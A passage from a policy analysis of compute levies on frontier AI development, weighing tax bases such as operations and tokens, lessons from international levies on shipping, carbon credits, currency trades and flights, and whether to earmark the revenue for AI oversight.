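The economic models differ because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a full-sized experiment. Operations became much cheaper over the decade, and developers bought far more of them per researcher, which suggests that compute can easily replace researchers' work. But full-sized experiments became more expensive, because frontier AI models grew faster than the price of computing fell.

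The data can't show which model is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every developer always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They based this assumption on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The blogger felipecalerof's estimate that final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute suggests a very different split. Two later papers leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this out of its model.

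AI systems now do part of this research, and because they run on chips, a compute levy could tax their work, unlike that of human researchers. A levy on all operations would do so, but a levy on training runs or on tokens sold to customers would not.

A levy would lose much of its effect if progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has increased productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is growing.

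### What each tax base misses

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three researchers at the University of Oxford, make the most detailed case for taxing tokens. In *Position*, they propose a surcharge on the price of tokens, such as 10 cents on every dollar, which governments would collect in the customer's country. The surcharge is meant to replace tax revenue that governments lose as AI displaces workers, and to give a share of the money to countries that have no AI companies. Following Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax final consumers but not businesses.

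Irwin and colleagues considered taxing operations instead of tokens. They concede that operations may be easier to audit, but argue that the number of operations is a poor guide to the value of the work. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves the operations needed to produce them. A tax on operations would fall by half even though the customer gets the same website, whereas Irwin and colleagues say a token tax would not change.

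That is true of a fixed charge per token, but Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of the price. If competition forces the developer to pass its savings on, the price falls and the tax falls with it. In practice, prices fall quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that the effective price of tokens had fallen 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic since the start of August. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem but create another. A developer could change how its model divides text so that each token held 20 percent more text, which would cut its tax by 17 percent without any other change.

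Token counts are also hard to check, because a reasoning model may produce many tokens that neither the customer nor an auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to verify the counts from outside the model. If that fails, they propose a standard charge for each type of model, with inspection of the model itself as a last resort. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two methods work reliably, so for now auditors would need the inspections that companies are most likely to resist. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud provider to report its token counts.

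| Tax base | More efficient training | Distillation | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Tax falls | Charges the student's run but misses a teacher trained elsewhere | Missed |
| All operations | Tax falls | Also charges for the teacher's answers, if taxed chips produce them | Charged |
| R&D compute | Tax falls | Charges for teacher, answers and student if one taxed developer makes them all | Charged inside the developer, missed for customers |
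| Spending on compute | Tax falls, and falls further as chips get cheaper | Charges for answers the developer buys but misses free models | Charged |
| Tokens sold | No direct effect | Charges for answers the developer buys, unless businesses are exempt | Charged |

The token tax is least affected by more efficient training, but only because it doesn't cover training. It also doesn't cover anything a developer does with its own models before selling access to them, including research by AI systems. A charge on all operations has the fewest gaps as a way to slow frontier AI development, because developers cannot avoid it by moving compute between training and inference or by relabeling it.

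Even a charge per operation misses improvements in how well chips work together. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. The charge would have grown in line with raw computing power.

### Which purpose suffers more?

Efficiency gains have not yet reduced what a levy could raise, because developers have used the savings to do more and their spending has kept growing. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year. At that rate of cost, a 0.1 percent charge would raise almost $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than CAISI requested for fiscal 2027. If developers shrank the levy's base,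 the finance ministry would see the shortfall in its receipts, and the legislature could switch to another base or divide a fixed budget among the same companies.

A levy meant to reduce risk can fail unnoticed. Suppose a government wants to halve frontier training compute, and the tax returns show that it has. If developers made up the difference with better data, distillation and longer thinking, their models would be as capable as before, but the returns and revenue would be the same as if capability had fallen.

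Even without a tax, developers have begun to improve models by having them use more compute to answer each question. Since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. A tax office that counted only training operations could have missed the reason for the faster rise. To know whether a levy was slowing capability growth, a government would have to test models, including unreleased ones, with both small and large amounts of compute per question.

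## What happened to international levies that tried to do both?

No international compute levy exists, so the closest evidence comes from international charges that governments have planned or collected on shipping, carbon credits, currency trades and air travel.

| Scheme | Purpose | Rate | Who collects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Framework for shipping | Cut emissions and fund cleaner shipping | $100 or $380 a tonne above set limits | A new international fund | Not adopted |
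| Adaptation Fund share | Raise money | 2% of carbon credits | The UN carbon market | Fund relies on donors |
| Tobin tax | Calm currency markets, later fund development | 1%, later as low as 0.005% | Each government | Never in force |
| Air-ticket levy | Buy medicines | €1 to €40 a ticket at first | Airlines, for governments | Still in force, at higher rates |
| Aviation offsets | Limit emissions | The market price of credits | Nobody, as airlines buy the credits | In force |

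### Shipping: a limit, a price and a fund

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, which produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 its members agreed to cut international shipping's net emissions to zero by about 2050. They still had to decide how to make shipowners comply, and *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes the two camps that formed.

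More than 60 countries, led by Pacific islands, supported a flat levy on every tonne of emissions but disagreed about the rate. The Pacific islands wanted at least $150 a tonne, and the European Union proposed $100. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own most of the world's merchant fleet, backed a levy of $20.

The other camp, which included China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, wanted a standard for cleaner fuel. Ships that missed the standard would buy credits, mainly from ships that beat it. These countries argued that a flat levy would damage developing countries' exports and raise food prices. A study the IMO commissioned from the UN's trade agency found that every option would cost the world economy something. The cheapest was a fuel standard plus a levy of $150 to $300 a tonne, with money going to the poorest countries and small islands.

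The compromise, the Net-Zero Framework, has two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy. In 2028 the looser limit is 4 percent below ordinary fuel and the stricter one is 17 percent below it. By 2035 they tighten to 30 and 43 percent. A ship pays $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two. DNV's *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)* adds that these prices apply only until 2030, and that a ship can cover the $380 part by buying surplus units from cleaner ships. It can cover the $100 part only by paying the new fund.

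A ship that burns ordinary fuel and emits 100 tonnes in 2028 would owe $1,520 for the 4 tonnes above the looser limit, $1,300 for the next 13 and nothing for the other 83. That averages $28 a tonne, not far above what the shipowners' association had offered. But the first tonne the ship avoids by switching to a cleaner fuel would save it $380. The framework therefore gives owners a strong reason to change fuel while collecting little from a typical ship. An owner who burns less of the same fuel by sailing more slowly would save only about $28 in charges for each tonne avoided, plus the cost of the fuel.

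Forecasts suggested that the compromise would fall short on both revenue and emissions. Gabbatiss reports that researchers at University College London expected it to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, while rewards for ships using the cleanest fuels might alone require $12 billion to $24 billion a year in the early 2030s. The researchers expected emissions in 2030 to be 10 percent below their 2008 level, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20 percent. A flat levy could have raised up to $60 billion a year, according to analysts cited in Sustainability Magazine's *Is Shipping’s First Carbon Levy ‘Too Little, Too Late’?* Stricter limits would have cut more emissions and, at least in the early years, raised more money, but the negotiators gave up some of both to win votes.

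### How the shipping deal stalled

The framework passed its first vote in April 2025 by 63 to 16. The United States had walked out of the talks, and the abstainers included Pacific islands, which thought the framework too weak. Adoption required a second vote, in which two-thirds of the treaty's members present and voting had to approve it.

That vote did not take place. The US government called the plan a "global carbon tax on Americans" and threatened its supporters with tariffs and sanctions. In October 2025 members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year (Global Trade Review, *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed*). The IMO denies that the framework is a carbon tax. It points out that ships within the limits pay nothing, and that the money would go to a dedicated fund for cleaner shipping and developing countries rather than to national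 treasuries.

Earmarking the money did not win over the opponents, and the fund itself drew opposition. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* reports that members disagreed at the spring 2026 session about whether to have a fund at all. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that by November several delegations were arguing that the treaty did not allow any compulsory contributions.

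The latest session ended on December 4, 2026, again without a vote on adoption. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline for a weaker text that members approved instead. The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that splits in two at some later date, and does not set the level of either. Companies that miss the limit could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying the fund, and might earn a return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work" and expected small islands to be the last to benefit.

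Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the new shipping emissions rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks on the text resume in April 2027. Most countries still support two limits and a fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

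Some of the opposition was to any rule strict enough to matter, whether a standard or a charge. Saudi Arabia, which opposed the levy, also led a group that wanted the looser limit for 2028 to be only 1.9 percent. But the fuel standard remains in the new text in some form, while the compulsory payments may be dropped.

No ship has paid the price yet, so nobody can say how shipowners would respond to it. Gao reports that the carbon intensity of shipping was 33.1 percent lower in 2025 than in 2008, but the IMO's efficiency rules of 2011 and 2021 and the cost of fuel are more likely reasons than a charge that has never applied. Many owners are still ordering ships that can run on two fuels, while others are ordering conventional ones. The shipowners' association says companies need certainty about the rules before they invest billions in new fuels.

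### A fund that lived on the price of carbon

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries protect themselves against climate change. Its founders gave it an income that didn't depend on donors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, a project that cut emissions in a developing country earned one credit per tonne, and richer countries could buy the credits to meet their own targets. The Fund received 2 percent of the credits, as UNFCCC's *Adaptation Fund* explains, and the World Bank sold them on its behalf. So

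income = 2% × credits issued × price of a credit.

The 2 percent share was meant only to raise money, even though it was part of a carbon market designed to cut emissions. If anything, it worked slightly against the market's aim, because it charged projects that reduced pollution and did not directly charge polluters.

The levy did well at first. Credit sales began in May 2009 and raised $188 million by the end of 2012, or about $51 million a year, according to Pueschel's *Setting up an Emission Reduction Mechanism for Adaptation*. But the price of credits collapsed from about €12 in 2011 to €0.54 in October 2013. REDD-Monitor (2013) reported that month that the Fund could no longer finance projects run by UN agencies. In 2016 the sales raised $1.33 million, less than 2 percent of the Fund's yearly target of $80 million.

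Pueschel lists several likely causes: few countries took part in Kyoto's trading system, the 2008 financial crisis reduced demand, and slow growth in Europe left the market with too many credits. None of these made poor countries any safer from floods or drought. The Fund's income depended on something unrelated to the need for its work, and an AI inspectorate funded by a percentage of compute spending would run the same risk.

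A fixed charge per credit would not have saved the levy. A charge set at 2 percent of a €12 credit would have been 24 cents, or 44 percent of the price when credits sold for 54 cents. An apportioned fee, which divides a set budget among the payers, would not have saved it either. Such a fee works only if payers would rather pay than leave, and the people running the projects could have stopped applying for credits.

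Donors have since replaced most of the lost income, though not reliably. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, the Fund had raised about 40 percent of its $300 million minimum target, or roughly $120 million, an official told Down To Earth (*Global Adaptation Fund Board got less than half of minimally required funding*). That is more than twice the levy's average annual income in its best years, but the projects waiting for money would cost over $1 billion. The carbon market set up by the 2015 Paris Agreement should also give the Fund a share, but that money had not arrived by June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Adaptation Fund enters Paris era with "dire" financial needs* (2026).

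### How Tobin's tax became two hundred times smaller

The American economist James Tobin proposed a tax on currency trades in 1972, as governments were giving up fixed exchange rates. He thought money could move between currencies so quickly that central banks could no longer set interest rates to suit their own economies. He wanted the tax to slow these movements or, as he put it, to throw sand in the wheels.

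Anyone who moves money into another currency and back pays the tax twice. To make the trip worthwhile, the foreign investment has to pay a higher yearly rate of interest than the one at home, by at least

2 × tax rate ÷ years abroad.

*A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), the text of a 1978 address, uses a 1 percent rate as an example. At that rate, an investor who bought three-month bonds abroad would need 8 percentage points of extra interest a year to break even. The table applies the same formula to rates suggested later.

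| Tax rate | Extra yearly interest needed for one week abroad | For three months | For one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| 0.5% | 52 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 0.1% | 10 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.005% | 0.5 points | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |

A company building a factory abroad would hardly notice even the highest rate, since it might leave its money there for ten years. The tax therefore discourages quick trades most, without any official having to decide which trades are speculative. A flat compute levy can't sort good uses from bad in this way.

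In 1978, Tobin treated the revenue from his currency tax as an afterthought, remarking that governments could pay it to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. By 1995 it had become a selling point. In a speech published as *The case for a tax on international monetary transactions*, he estimated that a 0.5 percent tax would raise about $500 billion a year, some of which might go to UN aid agencies. Currency trading then came to about $1 trillion a day. Taxing all of it at that rate over 240 trading days would have raised $1.2 trillion, so his estimate could hold even if more than half of the trading were exempt or disappeared. Tobin hoped the tax would eliminate much of the short-term trading.

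Campaigners for aid to poor countries took up the tax as a source of revenue, and the proposed rate fell. An article archived by Global Policy Forum gives the usual suggestion as 0.1 percent, though it still defends the tax mainly on grounds of stability. In 2010 an expert committee working for a group of governments interested in new sources of aid proposed 0.005 percent, which it expected to raise roughly $30 billion a year. The committee wanted a rate too low to disturb the market, and so hoped to avoid the fall in trading that Tobin had wanted.

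Even the higher rates may have been too low for their purpose. Davidson (1997) argued in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient* that a tax of the size usually proposed would barely deter short-term speculation and would probably discourage ordinary trade more. A speculator who expects a currency to lose 10 percent of its value next week still makes about 8 percent after paying a 1 percent tax twice. An importer with a 2 percent profit margin loses half of it by paying the tax once.

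Tobin wanted each government to collect the tax within its own borders. To keep traders from moving to untaxed countries, the IMF could make the tax a condition of membership, and small countries could keep everything they collected. No government ever put the tax into force. France and Belgium passed laws in the early 2000s that would take effect only if other European countries did the same, and they did not. Belgium's law used a variant by the German economist Paul Bernd Spahn, with a second, much higher rate for days of crisis.

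### Taxes on shares and bonds

Some countries taxed trades in shares and bonds instead of currencies. In 1984 Sweden introduced a tax of 1 percent on the purchase and resale of shares combined, and doubled it in 1986. By 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Officials expected a later tax on bond trades to raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it never raised more than 80 million. Sweden abolished the taxes in 1991.

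Britain has done much better with a 0.5 percent tax on share purchases, which raises billions of pounds a year. The tax applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer is, so moving the trade abroad doesn't avoid it. France introduced a similar tax in 2012 and used part of the proceeds for development aid. Both taxes raise steady money, but they exempt the financial firms that continually buy and sell shares to keep the market going, and those firms do much of the rapid trading that Tobin wanted to slow.

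### Small charges on flying

The levy on air tickets that helps to fund Unitaid was only ever meant to raise money. Unitaid is an international agency that lowers the price of medicines and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries and makes them easier to get. France, Brazil, Chile, Norway and Britain founded it in 2006. In July of that year France began adding €1 to the price of an economy ticket within Europe and €4 for a longer flight. Business and first-class passengers paid ten times as much, and airlines collected the levy with the fare.

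France expected its levy on air tickets to raise about €200 million a year, but at first it raised about €160 million. The levy had little effect on travel, and nobody wanted it to reduce travel. If the price elasticity of demand were 1, a €1 charge on a €100 fare would put off about one passenger in a hundred. France could act without a treaty because few travellers will go to an airport in another country to save a euro. Chile, South Korea and several African countries also introduced levies, but most of the money came from France.

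In March 2025 France raised its low charge on airline passengers to between €7.40 and €120, mainly to reduce its budget deficit. Once a government has a working levy, it can easily raise the rate for some other reason.

Airlines also have an international scheme that targets only emissions. Under CORSIA, run by the UN's aviation agency, airlines must buy carbon credits for emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level. The money goes to the sellers of the credits, not to a fund. Critics call the scheme ineffective because the credits are too cheap. Gabbatiss's comparison with the $380 shipping price implies that a credit cost about $4 in 2022 and $19 in April 2025.

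A government can describe a charge as a way to change behaviour and still set it too low to do so. If a tenth of an airline's emissions were above CORSIA's threshold, credits at $19 a tonne would cost it an average of $1.90 for each tonne it emitted. A passenger whose share of a long flight's emissions was one tonne would therefore pay less towards CORSIA than towards France's original €4 levy for medicines.

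### A proposal to tax AI for the climate

Some climate campaigners now want to add AI to the list of taxed activities. The Global Solidarity Levies Task Force, formed after the 2023 UN climate conference, looks for international levies that could raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year for climate action. Its co-chair is Laurence Tubiana, a former French diplomat who helped design the Paris Agreement. Tubiana (2024) wrote that taxes on fossil fuels, pollution and wealth would both "generate revenues" and "shape incentives".

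In July 2025 Tubiana extended the idea to technology. She said governments should certainly tax cryptocurrencies and should consider levies on AI because both use so much energy, according to e-mc2.gr's *Tax on AI and crypto could fund climate action*. Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect* reports that she conceded companies might move their data centres to avoid a levy and that the United States might resist.

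A levy for this purpose would serve neither aim of a compute levy well. The money would go to climate projects instead of AI oversight. Like the allowances in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a charge on electricity would reward efficiency instead of slowing AI. A tax on power station fuel would cut emissions more directly, whatever the electricity was used for.

The task force has had more success with flying. Eight countries, including France, Spain and Kenya, agreed in 2025 to work towards new charges on private jets and on business and first-class tickets. *Global Solidarity Levies to Finance the Low-Carbon Transition* (Pereira da Silva, Proctor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that worldwide levies on shipping and aviation could raise $100 billion to $150 billion a year. That is about ten times the forecast for the shipping framework, which governments have not managed to adopt. *Taxing high-emitting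 sectors could help pay for climate-induced loss and damage* (Chatham House, 2025) says such levies have long-term potential but are unlikely to raise much soon.

### How compute differs

Governments blocked the shipping framework before it began, the Adaptation Fund lost its income when its market slumped, and Swedish traders went to London. None of these outcomes resulted from the conflict Gordon and Patel describe, in which a tax that reduces the activity it targets also reduces its own revenue. The cases are therefore better evidence about getting a levy agreed and collected than about what happens once a high levy works.

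A levy on compute should be easier to collect, because most frontier compute belongs to or serves a handful of developers. The shipping framework would cover every ocean-going ship above 5,000 gross tonnes and needs a registry to track each one, and Tobin's tax would have involved banks and brokers all over the world. AI developers might support a low levy, as shipowners did, if it replaced a mixture of national charges. But each developer has far more to gain from fighting a high levy than any single shipowner does.

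Another advantage of shipping is that owners know how to meet its standard. They can switch to a fuel with lower emissions, and an inspector can check the fuel's certificate. No equivalent certificate exists for a safer computation, so a levy on compute can reward developers for using less of it but not for using it more safely.

The growth of computing power is a greater difficulty. Ships will start to comply in 2030 at the earliest, seven years after IMO members agreed on their goal. If the computing power of AI chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will multiply about 600 times in seven years. A threshold or a charge per operation that negotiators chose at the start would be badly out of date by the end. Tobin suggested letting the IMF change the tax rate within limits, and a compute treaty would need something similar. But governments that object to paying an international fund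 would probably object even more to one that could raise its own rates.

The largest difference between shipping and AI compute is where the tax base is. The United States is not one of the biggest shipping nations, so the other IMO members could approve the framework in April 2025 after it walked out. The United States later needed threats of tariffs and sanctions to help stop them. But the United States and China host most of the world's AI compute. A levy that left out the United States would miss most frontier developers, however many other countries signed. An agreement between those two governments alone would cover most of the base, without having to persuade two-thirds of more than 100 countries.

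Other countries also have less power over data centres than over ships. Governments can inspect any foreign ship that enters their ports, but a data centre stays in one country. A country with few data centres could tax the AI services its residents buy, but that would not directly charge for training. Only the few places that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, could charge for training compute abroad, by taxing exports.

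## Should the money go to oversight or to general budgets?

A legislature can put the money from a compute levy into the general budget or earmark it, which means binding it by law to a stated use. Under strong earmarking, the levy is an agency's only income, so it sets the agency's budget. Under weak earmarking, the law names a use for the levy, but the legislature can withdraw other money from that use.

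Suppose a regulator receives $100 million a year from general taxes, and a new levy earmarked for it raises another $100 million. The legislature could then legally withdraw $80 million of the general money, leaving the regulator with $120 million instead of $200 million. In effect, $80 million of the levy would have gone to the general budget.

Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, gives several examples of the weak form. Austria's 1998 budget earmarked 118 million schillings of revenue for the environment but planned to spend 618 million, leaving general taxes to cover about four fifths of the cost. Swiss law protects petrol tax revenue better by putting whatever transport doesn't need in one year into a special account for transport in later years.

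### Why tie the money to a use?

Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963) began the modern argument for earmarking. As Bös explains the model, officials divide a general budget between two services, and voters then choose only its total size. If officials give 90 percent of an AI budget to industry subsidies and 10 percent to inspection, voters who want $100 million of inspection have to approve $1 billion. A separate charge for inspection lets them choose that amount directly.

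This reasoning suits a petrol tax that pays for roads better than it suits a compute levy. Drivers pay the tax and use the roads, so they can judge whether more roads are worth a higher tax. Developers would pay a compute levy, but the inspections it funded would mostly protect other people.

Ergas, in *New policies create a new politics*, asks for a weaker connection, a rational relation between the tax and what it buys. An oversight charge has one, because more frontier compute means more to inspect. Ergas thinks this relation is missing when lotteries pay for culture, because the harm a lottery does is unrelated to what a theatre costs.

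Distrust of later governments is a better reason to earmark a compute levy. *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes* (Brett and Keen, 2000) models a government that cares about the environment and may lose power to one that doesn't. Earmarking makes spending less flexible, but it stops the next government from wasting the money.

Suppose the current government values an earmarked dollar at 80 cents. It values an unrestricted dollar at $1 if it stays in office and 50 cents if its opponents take over. Earmarking is then the better choice if the government has less than a 60 percent chance of staying in office. In Brett and Keen's model, too, weak politicians are the most likely to earmark.

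Earmarking also lets such a government set a higher tax than it otherwise would, though still below the full external cost. Glachant's *The political economy of emission tax design in environmental policy* (2002) observes that governments mostly earmark their pollution taxes and generally set them too low to change polluters' behaviour much. So earmarked pollution taxes have usually been better at raising money than at reducing harm.

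Voters seem to like earmarks. In a survey experiment published in 2011, Håkon Sælen and Steffen Kallbekken found that a majority of Norwegians would accept fuel taxes up to 15 percent higher if the government spent the revenue on environmental measures. Surveys about carbon taxes also find support for earmarking, partly because many people doubt that a higher price changes behaviour and expect the spending to cut emissions instead. Voters' preferences matter less for a compute levy, because few voters buy compute and the strongest opposition would come from companies.

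### What can go wrong?

An earmark ties spending to what the tax raises, which may have little to do with what the task requires. Ergas, writing in 2008 about Australian plans to fund clean-energy research from carbon permits, notes that revenue and spending needs can even move in opposite directions. If research is likely to succeed, the government should spend more on it but charge less for carbon today. The same could happen with AI. A promising safety method would lower the expected harm from each unit of compute, and therefore the right tax rate, just when the method needed money for testing.

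The best use of the money may also change. Bös describes a German state tax on water users that was meant to compensate farmers for environmental restrictions. When the tax raised more than the farmers were due, the state dropped the earmark. A government that earmarked a compute levy for inspecting large training runs could have the same problem if most of the danger moved to models already in use.

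Earmarking can also make an agency wasteful, because the agency doesn't have to compete for its money. Bös adds to Buchanan's model a minister who knows more than parliament about what a service costs and enjoys running a larger one. In this model, earmarking is less likely to be the best choice. Politicians who want to win votes choose it more often than those who want to increase welfare, and the service costs more than it should. Ergas reports that most empirical studies find earmarking does more harm than good, and gives the example of European road charges that pay for public transport, where many of the funded projects had very low returns.

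### Where the tobacco money went

*The broken bridge of public finance* (2020) argues that earmarking often becomes a "smokescreen" for moving money to unrelated programmes. Its main example is taxes on sugary drinks, but it also discusses cigarettes, whose makers have paid American states large sums for almost three decades.

In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. The settlement did not require the states to spend the money on reducing smoking, though many people expected them to spend much of it that way. Cary Gross and colleagues found in 2002 that the average state had received $28.35 per resident in 2001 and given about 6 percent of it, or $1.70, to tobacco control. Most of the rest went to other programmes or helped balance state budgets.

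The settlement money had an expected use but not a binding one, so the settlement is not evidence that a strong earmark would fail. The fees that tobacco companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration are a closer test of a strong earmark. Under the law that set the total at $712 million a year, the agency can spend the fees only on tobacco regulation and can't use any other money for that work. Legislators therefore have no general funding to withdraw when the fees arrive. The drawback is that the agency can't draw on general taxes when its work grows, as it did when electronic cigarettes spread.

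### When an agency needs the activity it polices

A corrective tax raises a problem that an ordinary earmark doesn't. If an agency lives on the tax, then

agency's income = tax rate × taxed compute.

If an agency funded by the levy adopted a safety rule that cut frontier compute by 30 percent, its income would also fall by 30 percent and it might have to lay off inspectors. This could influence even honest officials. Those who believe in their work can persuade themselves that a questionable training run is acceptable if stopping it would close the agency's laboratory.

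The tobacco settlement gave American states this kind of interest, because the companies' payments fall when cigarette sales fall. Some states also sold bonds that they would repay from future payments, which gave investors a stake in continued smoking. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss a payment to the states, and more than 30 states that had once sued the tobacco industry asked the court to reduce the bond.

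Most of the settlement money went into general budgets, so sending a levy to the treasury does not remove the conflict of interest, though it does dilute it. The 20 percent levy in the earlier example would supply less than half a percent of US federal revenue, but it would be the whole budget of an agency with no other income.

An apportioned fee has a fixed total, so the agency's income would stay the same if compute fell by 30 percent. The agency would still lose its income if the companies stopped frontier development. It might also exaggerate the danger when the legislature renewed the total, but this bias would at least be visible because the agency would have to argue for its budget in public.

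### Who would get the money under current proposals?

American lawmakers and technology executives have proposed several AI taxes, mostly on sales or company shares. The table compares what five proposals would do with the money.

| Proposal | Charge | Use of the money | How firmly it ties the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Public-interest jobs and some training | All receipts enter a trust fund |
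| Sanders's bill | New shares, until the public owns half of each company | Payments to Americans, health care, education and housing | Trust fund, but Congress chooses the split |
| Wyden's outline | "Low single-digit" percentage of data centres' receipts | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI's effect on the economy | Undecided |
| Mistral's levy | Share of AI providers' revenue in Europe, at a rate not yet named | European culture and new content | Central European fund |
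| Weinberg's plan | For example, 10% on token charges | Displaced workers, in a form chosen later | Legal "lockbox" outside the ordinary budget |

None of the five reserves money for supervising frontier developers. The electricity tax from Rep. Andrea Salinas, another Democrat, could pay for public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup, Leddy reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, would spend the proceeds of an AI tax on health care, jobs and education, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

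Oversight would need only a small share of the money raised. If AI companies had $100 billion of taxable revenue, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 billion. About a sixth of that would fund an agency the size of the IAEA, and less than 1 percent would cover what CAISI, the federal testing office, requested for 2027.

The tax rate in Casar's bill rises with unemployment, so its jobs programme can grow with the need for jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, grants could support work in 17 areas, including child care and housing, and up to 20 percent of the fund could go to training each year.

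In an article published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar described an AI tax as a way both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. The starting rates would do little to slow job losses. Even if customers paid the whole 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that they would use only about 1.5 percent less AI. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that taxing AI directly means taxing something that grows as unemployment grows. AI sales could also grow without putting many people out of work, but the rate is tied to unemployment, so it would then stay low. An AI safety agency could not copy this design, because no official statistic measures the danger of frontier AI the way the unemployment rate measures joblessness.

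Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would have companies pay a tax in new shares instead of cash. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, so the initial tax would not make its compute more expensive.

Later share sales would cost the company's owners more, because the company would have to issue the fund as many shares as it issued to investors. If it raised $10 billion by selling shares, its private shareholders would lose roughly $5 billion of value to the fund. Companies would have a reason to borrow instead, and those that couldn't borrow might buy less compute.

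Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. If the companies were worth $1 trillion in total, the fund would hold $500 billion and pay out up to $25 billion, or about $74 for each American. The companies would have to be worth almost $14 trillion for payments to match the $1,000 that Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025. Voters who received such payments would have a reason to want AI companies to keep growing, much as an agency funded by a compute tax would want compute to keep growing.

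The fund would also give the public some control through a seven-member commission, which would vote the public's shares with public safety as one of its goals. Sanders told reporters this would let Americans prevent harmful AI developments, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Half of the votes would be enough to block many proposals but not to pass one alone.

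The bill also bars the commission from voting in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This would stop it from running them as a cartel, but could also stop it from slowing them all down together. In the racing models, slowing one company achieves much less than slowing all of them.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which outlines Senator Ron Wyden's tax, aims for a "consistent revenue stream" and says the tax will not end data-centre development. Large companies that use their own data centres have no outside sales to tax, so the tax would apply to receipts estimated from their costs plus a normal profit. A compute levy on spending could use the same method to cover companies that own their chips.

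Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, argues that even a low tax rate on receipts could be ruinous. A model data centre with $220 million of revenue and a 15 percent margin makes $33 million in profit. A 3 percent tax on receipts would take $6.6 million, a fifth of that profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80 percent of profit, nothing would be left. In Charlotte, North Carolina, taxes would total about 44 percent of profit. The calculation assumes that the operator can't raise its prices, but it probably could while customers are competing for scarce compute. The calculation does show that a tax on receipts hits the least profitable operators hardest, and they don't necessarily create the most risk.

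**Mistral.** Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, wants all commercial AI providers in Europe to pay a share of their revenue into a fund for culture. In return, they would get legal protection for training models on material available online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Of the five proposals, this comes closest to Buchanan's link between paying and benefiting, because the companies that pay would also benefit. The creators whose work they used would not receive individual payments. The European Parliament has recommended against letting providers buy a global training licence for a flat fee.

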